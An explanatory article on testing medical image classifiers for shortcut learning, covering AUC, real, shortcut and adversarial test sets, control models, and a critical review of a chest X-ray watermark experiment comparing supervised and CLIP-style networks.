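# Testing image classifiers for shortcut use with shortcut, real and adversarial test sets

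## What is a shortcut, and why can an ordinary test set miss it?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that judges what a picture shows. Developers train it on images whose correct answers they already have, then test it on images they kept back. A network trained to detect a disease can do well on the kept-back images by relying on something that merely accompanies the disease in that collection, such as a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. One way to look for shortcut use is to run the network on three versions of the same test images: unaltered, with the cue on every positive case, and with the cue on every negative case.

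### Labels, scores and AUC

Much of the work on shortcuts in medical imaging uses chest X-rays. One chest X-ray can show several findings at once, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, so the classifiers are usually multi-label, meaning that the network outputs a separate score for each finding. The higher the score, the more strongly the output favours that finding. A label is the recorded answer, positive or negative, for one finding in one image.

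Radiologists can't re-read hundreds of thousands of images, so the labels mostly come from the reports they wrote at the time. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, with labels for 14 observations. A rule-based program searched the summary section of each report for listed phrases, classified each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combined the mentions into one label per observation. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), 12.78% of the training studies are labelled uncertain and 6.78% clearly positive, and developers have to decide whether to drop the uncertain labels or count them as positive or negative. The program also makes clear mistakes. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025)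 show a report that rules out signs of pneumonia but has an automatic label recording pneumonia as present. To check their models, Irvin and colleagues had three radiologists label a separate 200 studies from the images themselves.

The usual yardstick for scores is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of positives a classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for a positive call moves. The area has a simpler reading: it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Writing s⁺ and s⁻ for the two scores,

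AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻).

For example, a classifier might give scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three X-rays that are positive for edema (fluid in the lungs), and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to three that are negative. The positive at 0.9 outscores all three negatives, and the positives at 0.6 and 0.4 each outscore two. The positive therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible positive-negative pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.78. If the second positive had scored 0.7, it would have tied with the top negative. A tie counts as half a win, so the AUC would have been 7.5/9, or about 0.83.

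An AUC of 1 means that every positive image scores higher than every negative one, and an AUC of 0 means that every positive scores lower. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a network that gives every image the same score gets exactly 0.5. An AUC of 0 is the worst result for a patient, but a network with no information about edema would not get it, except by luck on a tiny test set. The scores have to separate positives from negatives perfectly but in the wrong order, so multiplying them all by −1 changes the AUC to 1.

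In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) report a milder case. They used AUC to measure how well a property of a network's heatmaps separated its correct decisions from its errors. Among findings that one network had left unflagged, the AUC for X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi was 0.221, well below the chance level of 0.5, and they call the property "informative in reverse".

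AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cut-off. In the same study, a network trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) still had an AUC above 0.82 for edema at Stanford. But at the cut-off that suited the NIH data, it flagged 0.8% of the edema cases at Stanford, compared with 42.4% at the NIH.

### What makes a cue a shortcut

A shortcut is an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the condition, so the link can disappear or reverse in other data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularize the term, applying it to failures from many parts of machine learning. Its medical example is a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The classifier could identify the hospital,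 for instance from a metal token on the scan, and use that hospital's pneumonia rate to predict fairly well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". The phenomenon is older than the term, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists other names for it, including spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

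The hospital example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the images at all, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' pooled images. Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The token made this easy, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions per image each indicated the right hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would probably not have removed the cue.

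Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, made the first attempt to define shortcuts by their causal relation to the target a model predicts. They imagine a COVID-19 classifier trained at four hospitals and deployed at a fifth. Infection clouds the lungs at any hospital, so the path from infection to lung opacity stays the same. Infection also influences which hospital admits the patient, and the hospital puts its watermark on the image. This second path breaks if the fifth hospital uses a different watermark or none. They define a shortcut feature as one with at least one path to the target that differs between training and deployment, while every path of a non-shortcut feature stays the same. They also describe irrelevant features, such as the number of ribs, which have no path to the target in the training data and are discarded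 by a network given enough examples. Opacity and watermark both improve prediction on the training data, so telling them apart requires outside knowledge of causes. They admit that their scheme is informal, since they give no measure of how far a path may change before it counts as broken.

So the same watermark can be a shortcut for one use and harmless for another. *Feature salience* (2026) goes further and calls shortcut learning "not inherently problematic". In one of its examples, a photographer prefers to photograph dogs, and a classifier links the photographer's style to dogs. The classifier works until the test pictures come from other people or the photographer starts photographing cats.

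In medicine, relying on a cue can be a problem even when its link to the diagnosis is stable. Zech and colleagues point out that a chest drain, which treats a collapsed lung, could serve as a cue for that diagnosis at any hospital, but a network relying on it might miss patients who do not have a drain yet.

### Why held-out images from the same source are not enough

Developers usually split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then come from the same distribution, meaning that the same process produced them, so features that occur with a label in training occur with it about as often in the test set.

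Geirhos and colleagues show the consequence with a toy problem in which a network must tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the problem: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three do well on a random held-out sample, so the test score does not show which rule the network learned. The network had learned position, and its performance fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere.

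Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, offers a medical thought experiment. Suppose scanner brand predicts disease in the training data and is far easier to recognise than the disease. A network can then reach perfect accuracy on that data by identifying only the brand. On a balanced test set, where each brand supplies half of the diseased and half of the healthy cases, its accuracy would be 50%.

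Public collections can come close to that thought experiment, because people assemble them from whatever images are available. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee; preprint 2020, journal version 2021) examined a kind of dataset then common in COVID-19 research, in which all the positive images came from one source and all the negatives from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, even the style of the left and right markers, therefore predicted the label perfectly. Similar datasets are still in use. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), for example, uses a public brain-scan collection in which almost all the images without a tumour come from a single source.

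Even data from a single hospital can contain shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% versus 32.8%). A network told the two departments' images apart without error.

A same-source test can give a higher score to a network that does worse on images from elsewhere. Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network had an AUC of 0.739 on held-out images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third source, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals'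 images and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana images included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The rise is much more certain, and it came from making the hospital more informative about the label.

### Why another hospital helps only in part

The Indiana images revealed something that the internal test had missed, and testing at an outside hospital is standard advice. Such a test introduces distribution shift, meaning that the images or labels follow different patterns from those in training. The patients may be older, the scanners newer, the disease rarer or the labelling stricter.

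This also makes a lower AUC at the new hospital hard to interpret. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on audio spoofing, explains that a change in recording conditions degrades almost any model, so the drop does not show that the model learned the wrong features.

When a chest X-ray classifier does worse on a new dataset, shortcuts are one of several possible explanations. Rafferty and colleagues trained seven network designs on each of four public datasets and tested them on all four. One design's AUC fell from 0.879 on the dataset it was trained on, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, to 0.501 on CheXpert. A network of the same design could identify an image's source dataset almost without error, so shortcuts were available. But the patients also differed between datasets, and two radiologists who checked a sample of the labels disagreed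 with many of them.

The AUC can also rise. Chapagai and colleagues found that their NIH-trained network's AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, averaged over the findings the two datasets share, and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on the X-rays from Hanoi. They think cleaner labels may explain the rise, since five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while a program had extracted the NIH labels from reports. Better labels could also raise the AUC of a network that relies on shortcuts, which could hide the drop caused by a shortcut that stopped working.

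DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations before attributing a drop in performance to shortcuts. Their networks for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources as the training data, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from outside sources. The gap persisted when they tried simpler networks, when they tried a simpler labelling scheme, and when they counted as positive only those outside images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This left shortcuts as the best explanation. They also warn against trusting the remaining performance, because an external test can't reveal a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. For example, if men and women differ in their rate of COVID-19 at both hospitals, and a network can infer sex from an X-ray, then part of its outside AUC may come from sex.

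### Changing only the cue

A more direct approach is to keep the images and alter the suspected cue. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, did this by stamping symbols on chest X-rays. They named one of their test sets "adversarial", in the sense that the symbols appear on images where they point to the wrong answer. This differs from the usual meaning in machine learning, where an adversarial example is an image with a tiny change, often invisible to people, computed to make a particular network fail. Palepu and Beam's symbols are visible and the same for every network.

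Each network scores the same X-rays three times: as collected (the real test set), with the symbol added to every image that is positive for the label (the shortcut test set), and with the symbol added to every image that is negative for it (the adversarial test set). Patients, scanners and labelling errors are identical in all three, so any difference between the AUCs comes from the symbol. A control model, trained in the same way on images without symbols, shows how much the symbol affects a network that has not learned to use it. If a network ignores the symbol, its three AUCs for that finding are about the same. If it has learned to give higher scores when the symbol is present, the symbol raises the scores of the positives on the shortcut set, moving the AUC towards 1, and those of the negatives on the adversarial set, lowering the AUC. When the symbol influences the score more than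 the lungs do, most negatives score higher than most positives and the AUC drops below 0.5, towards 0, where every negative scores higher than every positive.

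## How are the three test sets built?

A planted shortcut is a cue that the experimenter adds to the images. The three test sets can reveal such a shortcut only if the network had a chance to learn it, so Palepu and Beam began with the training images.

### Planting the symbols in the training data

The training X-rays came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, released 377,110 of them, with labels that two programs had extracted from the written reports. Palepu and Beam used five of the findings: atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation, edema and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They gave each finding its own symbol and treated each X-ray as follows:

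1. With probability 0.9 they altered the X-ray. Otherwise they left it as it was.
2. If they altered it, then with probability 0.9 they stamped on the symbols of all the findings for which it was positive. Otherwise they stamped on the symbols of all the findings for which it was negative.

Take an X-ray that is positive for edema and pleural effusion and negative for the other three findings. It has an 81% chance of getting the edema and effusion symbols, a 9% chance of getting the three wrong ones, and a 10% chance of getting none. For any single finding, then,

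P(symbol | positive) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

P(symbol | negative) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

How well the symbol predicts the finding also depends on how common the finding is. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 X-rays are positive for atelectasis. About 162 of those 200 carry the atelectasis symbol, and so do about 72 of the 800 negatives. The probability that an X-ray with the symbol is positive is 162/(162 + 72), or about 69%. Without the symbol, the probability is about 5%.

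The programs marked atelectasis as positive in 19.8% of the Boston studies, close to the 20% in this example. They marked consolidation as positive in only 4.6%, and by the same calculation, only about 30% of X-rays with the consolidation symbol show consolidation. Both results depend on counting a finding as negative when the report does not mention it. Without that assumption, there would be hardly any negatives for atelectasis, because the reports explicitly ruled it out in just 0.4% of studies.

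A rare finding does not make its symbol less useful for ranking, because AUC compares one positive with one negative, however many there are of each. Suppose a share p of the positives and a share q of the negatives carry a cue, and a network scores images by the cue alone. It ranks a pair correctly when only the positive has the cue, wrongly when only the negative has it, and otherwise gives a tie. This works out to

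AUC = ½ + (p − q)/2,

or 0.86 for the symbols in the training data. A network could do better still by reading all five symbols together. If patients with one of the findings greatly outnumber patients with four, an X-ray with four symbols probably got the wrong set, which points to the finding whose symbol is missing.

Palepu and Beam concede that these links are probably stronger than those in a typical dataset. They chose strong links to make shortcut use easier to see.

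### Altering the test images

The test images are the 234 X-rays from 200 Stanford patients that three radiologists labelled for CheXpert. Each radiologist rated every finding as present, uncertain but likely, uncertain but unlikely, or absent. Irvin and colleagues counted the first two ratings as positive and the last two as negative, then took the majority vote. This leaves no uncertain labels, which helps because where the symbol goes depends on whether the X-ray is positive or negative.

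Each finding has its own shortcut and adversarial test sets, which contain only that finding's symbol. This makes ten altered sets for the five findings. The same real test set is used for all five, so each network has fifteen AUCs, three for each finding.

The altered sets are more extreme than the training data, where the symbol was on 81% of the positives and 9% of the negatives. In the shortcut set, the symbol is on all of the positives and none of the negatives, and in the adversarial set, it is on all of the negatives and none of the positives.

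All three sets use the same 234 X-rays, so they don't differ in case difficulty. Some edema is obvious, and some is so faint that radiologists disagree about it. If the adversarial set came from different patients and happened to include more faint cases, its AUC would be lower even for a network that didn't use the symbol. With shared X-rays, the network has to rank each faint case against the same negatives in every set.

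The real test set can contain other shortcuts. Johnson and colleagues explain that X-ray machines can write text into the image itself, such as the time or the patient's position, and they found some images marked with a hospital location, such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit). A network may well use such marks, but they are the same in all three versions of an X-ray, so they can't by themselves make one AUC differ from another.

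*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term contrastive evaluation for tests on modified versions of the same input, and points out that they allow analysis of single examples, whereas an average can hide the pattern. The watermark sets also allow this, because the real set contains every X-ray without the symbol and the two altered sets together contain every X-ray with it. For each finding, a network needs to score only 468 images, two versions of each X-ray, and an experimenter can then see how far the symbol moved each patient's score.

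### Sampling existing images instead

Some cues, such as a patient's sex or age in an X-ray, are hard to add to an image, although image-generating models can now attempt some of these edits. For such cues, researchers select existing images so that the cue appears with the label more or less often.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* does this for pleural effusion and sex in CheXpert. The two properties give a two-by-two table: men with an effusion, men without, women with and women without. For training, its researchers drew 95% of the images from two opposite cells, men with an effusion and women without one, and 5% from the other two. They kept both properties close to an even split, so in every 1,000 images about 475 came from each common cell and 25 from each rare one. They then made three test sets:

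- The original set is the test data as provided, with 2,183 images from 827 patients.
- The balanced set is a sample in which sex and effusion are unrelated.
- The inverted set is a sample in which 95% of the images come from the two cells that were rare in training.

A network that classified images only by sex would have an AUC of 0.95 on images sampled like the training data, 0.5 on the balanced set and 0.05 on the inverted set. The inverted set thus resembles an adversarial test set, except that sex still predicts the correct label in 5% of its images.

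Selecting images to remove a shortcut also changes which patients are in the test set. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tested a fracture detector on 5,970 hip X-rays, of which 207 showed a fracture. To break the link between fracture and other variables, such as age or scanner, they kept all 207 fractures and chose about as many fracture-free X-rays from similar patients, which left between 405 and 416 images. The mean age in the set was 67 when they chose the fracture-free X-rays at random and 75 when they matched them for age and sex. Both sets contained the same fractures, so the matched patients without fractures must have been much older. If older hips are harder to read, the AUC could fall for that reason alone.

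Badgeley and colleagues used the randomly chosen set to check the sampling. The detector's AUC was 0.78 on the full test data and 0.77 on the random set, so neither the smaller size nor the rise in fracture rate from 3% to 50% had much effect. The random set did not have the change in age, so this check does not cover it.

Each added cue increases the number of combinations that the test sets must cover. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) linked pleural effusion to both sex and age, which makes eight combinations. They had to split age into two groups, under 50 and over 60, and leave out patients in between. CheXpert was still large enough to supply 2,692 images for the inverted set and 4,432 for the balanced one, but their brain scans supplied only 538 for the inverted set. The researcher also has to name the suspected cues in advance, a limitation they state for their training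 method that applies equally to this way of sampling.

### Adding the cue to both classes

An experimenter can also plant a cue in the training images and then add it equally often to positive and negative test images, so that it no longer predicts the label. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) does this with chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Its cues are faint random noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, and a small square in a varying place. The paper also tests each network on a set without any cue.

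This is a gentler test than an adversarial set. If half of each class has the cue, then only the negative has it in a quarter of the positive-negative pairs, only the positive has it in another quarter, and both or neither have it in the rest. The cue therefore misleads the network in a quarter of the pairs, compared with every pair in an adversarial set.

Some experiments omit the adversarial set, in which the shortcut is misleading. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* tests networks on one set with the same shortcuts as in training and one without them. *ICON decomposition* (2026) likewise measures reliance on an artificial microscope-lens mark in skin images as the gain in accuracy over a clean test set. This design is limited because a good network has little room to improve. If its AUC is 0.95 on the clean images, the shortcut can raise it by at most 0.05, but could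 lower it by up to 0.95 on an adversarial set.

| Construction | What stays the same | What changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, shortcut and adversarial sets | Patients, images apart from the cue, and labels | The cue is on no image, every positive or every negative | A cue the experimenter can add convincingly |
| Original, balanced and inverted sets | Each individual image | The choice of patients, and with it how often cue and label occur together | A record of the cue for every image, and enough images in the rarest combination |
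| Clean set, and a set with the cue equally common in both classes | Patients, images apart from the cue, and labels | The cue is absent, or present but uninformative | A cue the experimenter can add convincingly |
| Clean set and shortcut set only | Patients, images apart from the cue, and labels | The cue is absent, or occurs with the label as in training | A cue the experimenter can add, and a clean score low enough to leave room for a rise |

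For a cue that is easy to add to an image, the real, shortcut and adversarial sets are the best choice because they give the largest contrast with the same patients. Sampling is the fallback for sex, age and other attributes that an experimenter can't add to an image.

### Why a control model is necessary

Adding a cue to an image can hurt a network's performance even if the network never learned to use the cue. A symbol near the bottom of the lung might cover a small effusion and so lower the scores of some positives in the shortcut set. In the adversarial set, the symbol would have no effusion to cover. The control model, which never saw the cue in training, therefore has to score all three sets. Any change in its AUC comes from the altered images, not from a learned link between symbol and label.

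In tests by Boland and colleagues, the control had an AUC of 0.754 on clean chest X-rays and almost the same with either kind of square (0.755 and 0.752), but only 0.709 with noise. On the skin images, noise lowered its AUC from 0.811 to 0.749. They suspect that noise destroys fine texture that helps with the diagnosis. The effect was larger at a fixed cut-off, where the share of malignant lesions that the control caught differed by about 41 percentage points between images with and without noise. Anyone who tested only the network trained on noise would have blamed its entire drop in performance on shortcut learning.

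The symbols on the chest X-rays pass this check because the average AUC of Palepu and Beam's standard control network stayed between 0.865 and 0.866 on all three sets.

One control may not be enough, because networks that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training) can learn different shortcuts, according to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training several networks of each kind shows how much of the gap between the kinds is due to chance.

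A control is harder to find for sampled sets, because every X-ray comes from a patient who has a sex. The closest substitute is a network trained on data in which sex and disease are unrelated.

### Keeping patients apart

The test patients must also be absent from the training data. Otherwise, the network can memorise a patient's anatomy along with the diagnosis, and may then score that patient correctly whatever symbol is on the image. That could make a network that relies on the shortcut look more resistant than it is.

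Memorising can greatly inflate results. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* cites an experiment by Yagis and colleagues on brain scans, each made up of many slices. Accuracy was 94% when they divided the slices between training and test data regardless of patient, but 66% when they kept all of a patient's slices in the same set.

Removing duplicate files does not remove patient overlap, since two X-rays of the same person are different files. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* points out that finding such overlap requires patient or examination identifiers, which some public collections do not release.

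Palepu and Beam avoided the problem by training on images from Boston and testing on images from Stanford. They trained their networks further on 1% of CheXpert's training images, but the 234 test images are CheXpert's validation set, which shares no patients with the training set, as *SHAMSUL* (2023) notes.

### A recipe

1. Choose a label and a cue, and remove images that already contain the cue. For instance, the researchers behind *ICON decomposition* left out 795 skin images with a natural lens mark before adding artificial ones.
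2. Divide the data by patient before altering anything.
3. Decide what share of the positive and negative training images will carry the cue, and work out the AUC of the cue alone. To test an existing network for a cue it may already have learned, skip this step.
4. Train one group of networks on the altered images and a control group on the same images without the cue, with the same settings and several random seeds. For an existing network, train only the controls, on data without the cue.
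5. Make a copy of every test image with the cue on it. Look at the copies after resizing and cropping, in case the cue has fallen outside the frame.
6. Put together the real set (no copies), the shortcut set (copies of the positives, originals of the negatives) and the adversarial set (originals of the positives, copies of the negatives).
7. Compute the control's AUC for that label on all three sets. If it changes noticeably, make the cue smaller or move it, and start again from step 3.
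8. Compute the same three AUCs for the network under test, and compare their differences with the control's.

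## What did the chest X-ray watermark experiment find?

Palepu and Beam presented the experiment at a machine learning workshop in 2022. It tested whether a network relies less on shortcuts when it learns from radiologists' written reports instead of positive and negative labels. A report may describe the outline of the heart or a newly inserted catheter, but it can't mention a symbol added to the X-ray afterwards. A network that learns to connect images with reports might therefore ignore the symbol. Their slides show that the symbols were letters: A for atelectasis, C for cardiomegaly, N for consolidation, E for edema and P for pleural effusion.

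### Learning from labels and learning from reports

Both kinds of network processed the images with a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer design. The supervised kind ended in an output layer and learned to match the labels.

The other kind followed CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), the method of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP trains an image network alongside a text network. Each turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (128 of them in the X-ray experiment). The cosine similarity of two embeddings, on a scale from −1 to 1, measures how closely they point in the same direction. Palepu and Beam trained on batches of 32 X-rays with their reports. Writing sᵢⱼ for the similarity between X-ray i and report j, the loss for X-ray i is, apart from a scaling factor on the similarities,

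Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ].

The loss is small when X-ray i is much closer to its own report than to the other 31. This training does not use labels.

A CLIP-style network has no output layer for edema or any other finding, so Palepu and Beam used zero-shot scoring, which compares X-rays with text instead of using a trained classifier. For each finding, they averaged the embeddings of 50 reports from X-rays that were positive for that finding alone. An X-ray's edema score is the similarity between its embedding and the edema average. The scores aren't probabilities, but they can still be used to calculate AUC, which depends only on how they rank the X-rays.

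Palepu and Beam trained two networks of each kind, one on clean X-rays and one on X-rays with symbols. They then fine-tuned all four by training them further on a smaller set of 2,235 clean X-rays from CheXpert. For this step, they gave the CLIP-style networks an output layer like the one in the supervised networks. The AUCs below are averages over the five findings.

| Network | Original training images | Real set | Shortcut set | Adversarial set |
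|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Clean | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Supervised | With symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Supervised, fine-tuned | Clean | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Supervised, fine-tuned | With symbols | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP-style, zero-shot | Clean | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| CLIP-style, zero-shot | With symbols | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| CLIP-style, fine-tuned | Clean | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
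| CLIP-style, fine-tuned | With symbols | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

### The supervised network relied on the symbols almost completely

On clean test images, the supervised network trained with symbols had an AUC of 0.872, about the same as the control's 0.866. A developer with only the real test set would have had no reason to prefer the control.

On the adversarial set, the control stayed at 0.865, while the network trained with symbols fell to 0.001. That network scored a healthy X-ray with the symbol above a diseased one without it in about 99.9% of the pairs. It had learned something about lungs, since it could rank X-rays without symbols as well as the control, but it relied on the symbol whenever one was present. It probably had to learn about lungs because a tenth of its training images had no symbols.

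Fine-tuning on clean images hardly helped. The adversarial AUC rose only to 0.012, and the AUC on the real set fell from 0.872 to 0.814. Palepu and Beam call the supervised network "stubborn" on their poster, and report in their slides that its loss on clean validation images did not fall to the control's in the same number of training rounds. The loss curves are weak evidence that the network still relied on the symbols, since the validation images had none. The adversarial AUC of 0.012 is much better evidence, but it is not very surprising, because the fine-tuning images had no symbols either. If a network gives too much weight to the letter E, this causes no mistakes on images without an E, so the training has little to correct.

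### Did training on reports reduce the reliance?

After fine-tuning, the CLIP-style network trained with symbols had an adversarial AUC of 0.648, compared with 0.012 for the supervised one. Palepu and Beam conclude that learning from text reduced the reliance on shortcuts. They attribute this to the detail in the reports, because a cue that only predicts a label is less useful for matching a detailed description.

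The zero-shot results make this explanation doubtful. Before fine-tuning, the CLIP-style network had an AUC of 0.946 on the shortcut set and 0.165 on the adversarial set. It had learned the symbols from training on images and reports, although no report mentions them. This is probably because X-rays marked with an E usually came with reports describing edema, so detecting the E helped to match the two. The supervised network's AUC on the adversarial set was even lower, at 0.001, but both networks were far below chance.

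Most of the difference between the two kinds of network therefore appeared during fine-tuning, which was not done the same way for both. The supervised network kept its output layer, which had been trained on images with symbols, including any weights that connected the letter E to a high edema score. The CLIP-style network got a new output layer trained only on clean images, so that layer could not learn directly that an E means edema. Some of the reliance on symbols could survive in the underlying image features, which would explain why the AUC still dropped from 0.804 on the real set to 0.648 on the adversarial set. But a supervised network with a new output layer might have improved just as much. None of the eight networks in the table tests this, although the control would have been easy to add.

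The CLIP-style networks also had other advantages. Their text network had already trained on radiology reports, and their loss had an extra term that drew together two randomly altered copies of the same X-ray, which needs no text. With one network of each kind, there is no way to tell how much each difference contributed.

Adding a new output layer is, however, a normal way to use a pretrained image network. A hospital that did so with clean local data might well end up with a network that relies less on the old symbols, whatever the reason. The experiment supports that practical claim better than it supports the claim about text.

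The benefit came with lower performance on real images, which the paper plays down. Palepu and Beam write that the fine-tuned CLIP-style networks did "comparably to or slightly better than" the supervised ones. But in their table, the CLIP-style network trained on clean images has an AUC of 0.812 on the real set, against 0.867 for its supervised counterpart. It was slightly ahead on cardiomegaly and consolidation, and behind on the other three findings, especially atelectasis. They also write that the CLIP-style network trained with symbols still fails "almost half of the time" on adversarial examples, but its AUC of 0.648 means that it ranked about 35% of the pairs wrongly.

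### The attribution maps

Palepu and Beam also used integrated gradients to see which pixels influenced the scores. This method fades an image in from black and adds up how strongly the score responds to each pixel along the way. To reduce noise, they averaged the maps over several slightly altered copies of each image. In their example, the map of the supervised network trained with symbols was concentrated on the symbol. Across all the test images, adding a symbol changed the CLIP-style network's maps much less than the supervised network's.

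They take this consistency as further evidence that the CLIP-style network resisted the shortcut. But they made the maps before fine-tuning, when moving the symbols from the positives to the negatives lowered that network's AUC from 0.946 to 0.165. Its rankings nearly reversed while its maps looked stable, perhaps because a symbol covers few pixels and can shift a score a good deal without changing most of the map. Similar maps are poor evidence that a network ignores a cue, and the AUCs should count for more here.

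### Evidence from ordinary photographs

The hope that text makes image networks more robust goes back to the original CLIP work. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* compared CLIP with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Those networks lose accuracy on photographs from other sources, and zero-shot CLIP reduced the loss by up to 75%. But most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers trained a last layer on CLIP's features with ImageNet labels. The X-ray experiment found roughly the reverse, since fitting a last layer to X-rays without symbols went along with less reliance on symbols. In both cases, the result seems to depend a lot on the data used to train the last layer.

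In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested the effect of watermarks on photographs. Many ImageNet pictures of cartons have Chinese writing across the middle, so the researchers put a similar transparent watermark on every validation image. The accuracy of a supervised ResNet-50 fell 26.7 percentage points, from 76.1% to 49.4%, while three zero-shot CLIP models lost only 3.6 to 4.9 points.

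Most of the CLIP models' apparent advantage over the ResNet came with their architecture. They were large vision transformers, a newer kind of network. A large vision transformer with ordinary supervised training on ImageNet lost 6.2 points, against 4.4 and 4.9 for the two CLIP models of about the same size. Training on text may account for the remaining point or two, although the CLIP models also had far more training images. The CLIP models still used the watermark, which raised their accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found carton pictures with watermarks in LAION, a web collection used to train some CLIP models.

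In the same table, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet images without labels or text lost 20.7 points, compared with 26.7 for the supervised one. Image-only training of this kind may therefore reduce reliance on the watermark a little by itself, and so might the extra image-to-image term in the X-ray experiment. But the watermark raised the image-only network's accuracy on cartons by 44 points, slightly more than the supervised network's 40.

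Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a closer parallel to the planted symbols in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They gave each of nine object classes its own background colour in 80% of the training images, then fine-tuned pretrained CLIP models with either the CLIP loss or ordinary supervised training. When the colours changed, the CLIP loss gave no real advantage, whether the captions named only the object or the background colour as well. They also prove that a simplified linear version of CLIP, with one genuine feature and one spurious one, makes large errors when the spurious feature is prominent, almost always matches the label in training, and then indicates the wrong label in testing. Bleeker (2024) similarly reports, in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, that contrastive models trained on image-text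 data with synthetic shortcuts mainly learned the shortcuts, whether they were trained from scratch or only fine-tuned.

Wang and colleagues also built a test from animal photographs. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. CLIP models generally lost more accuracy on the unusual backgrounds than supervised ImageNet networks did. This comparison is biased against CLIP because Wang and colleagues chose backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly. They did this because most earlier tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet networks and so favoured CLIP. The colour experiment is not biased towards either kind of model.

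A network can also learn to use image features that the text leaves out. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) study the faint traces that a camera and its settings leave in a picture. Photographs with captions about football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. They trained ResNet-50s with the CLIP loss on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images. The link between topic and camera settings was weaker than usual in one set, typical in another and stronger in the third. The stronger the link, the more the camera traces interfered when the network searched for another picture of the same thing. People seldom put the exposure time in a caption, but the network could still use it to guess what the caption was about. By the same reasoning, a network could use an E on an X-ray to guess what the accompanying text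 says, even if the text never mentions the E.

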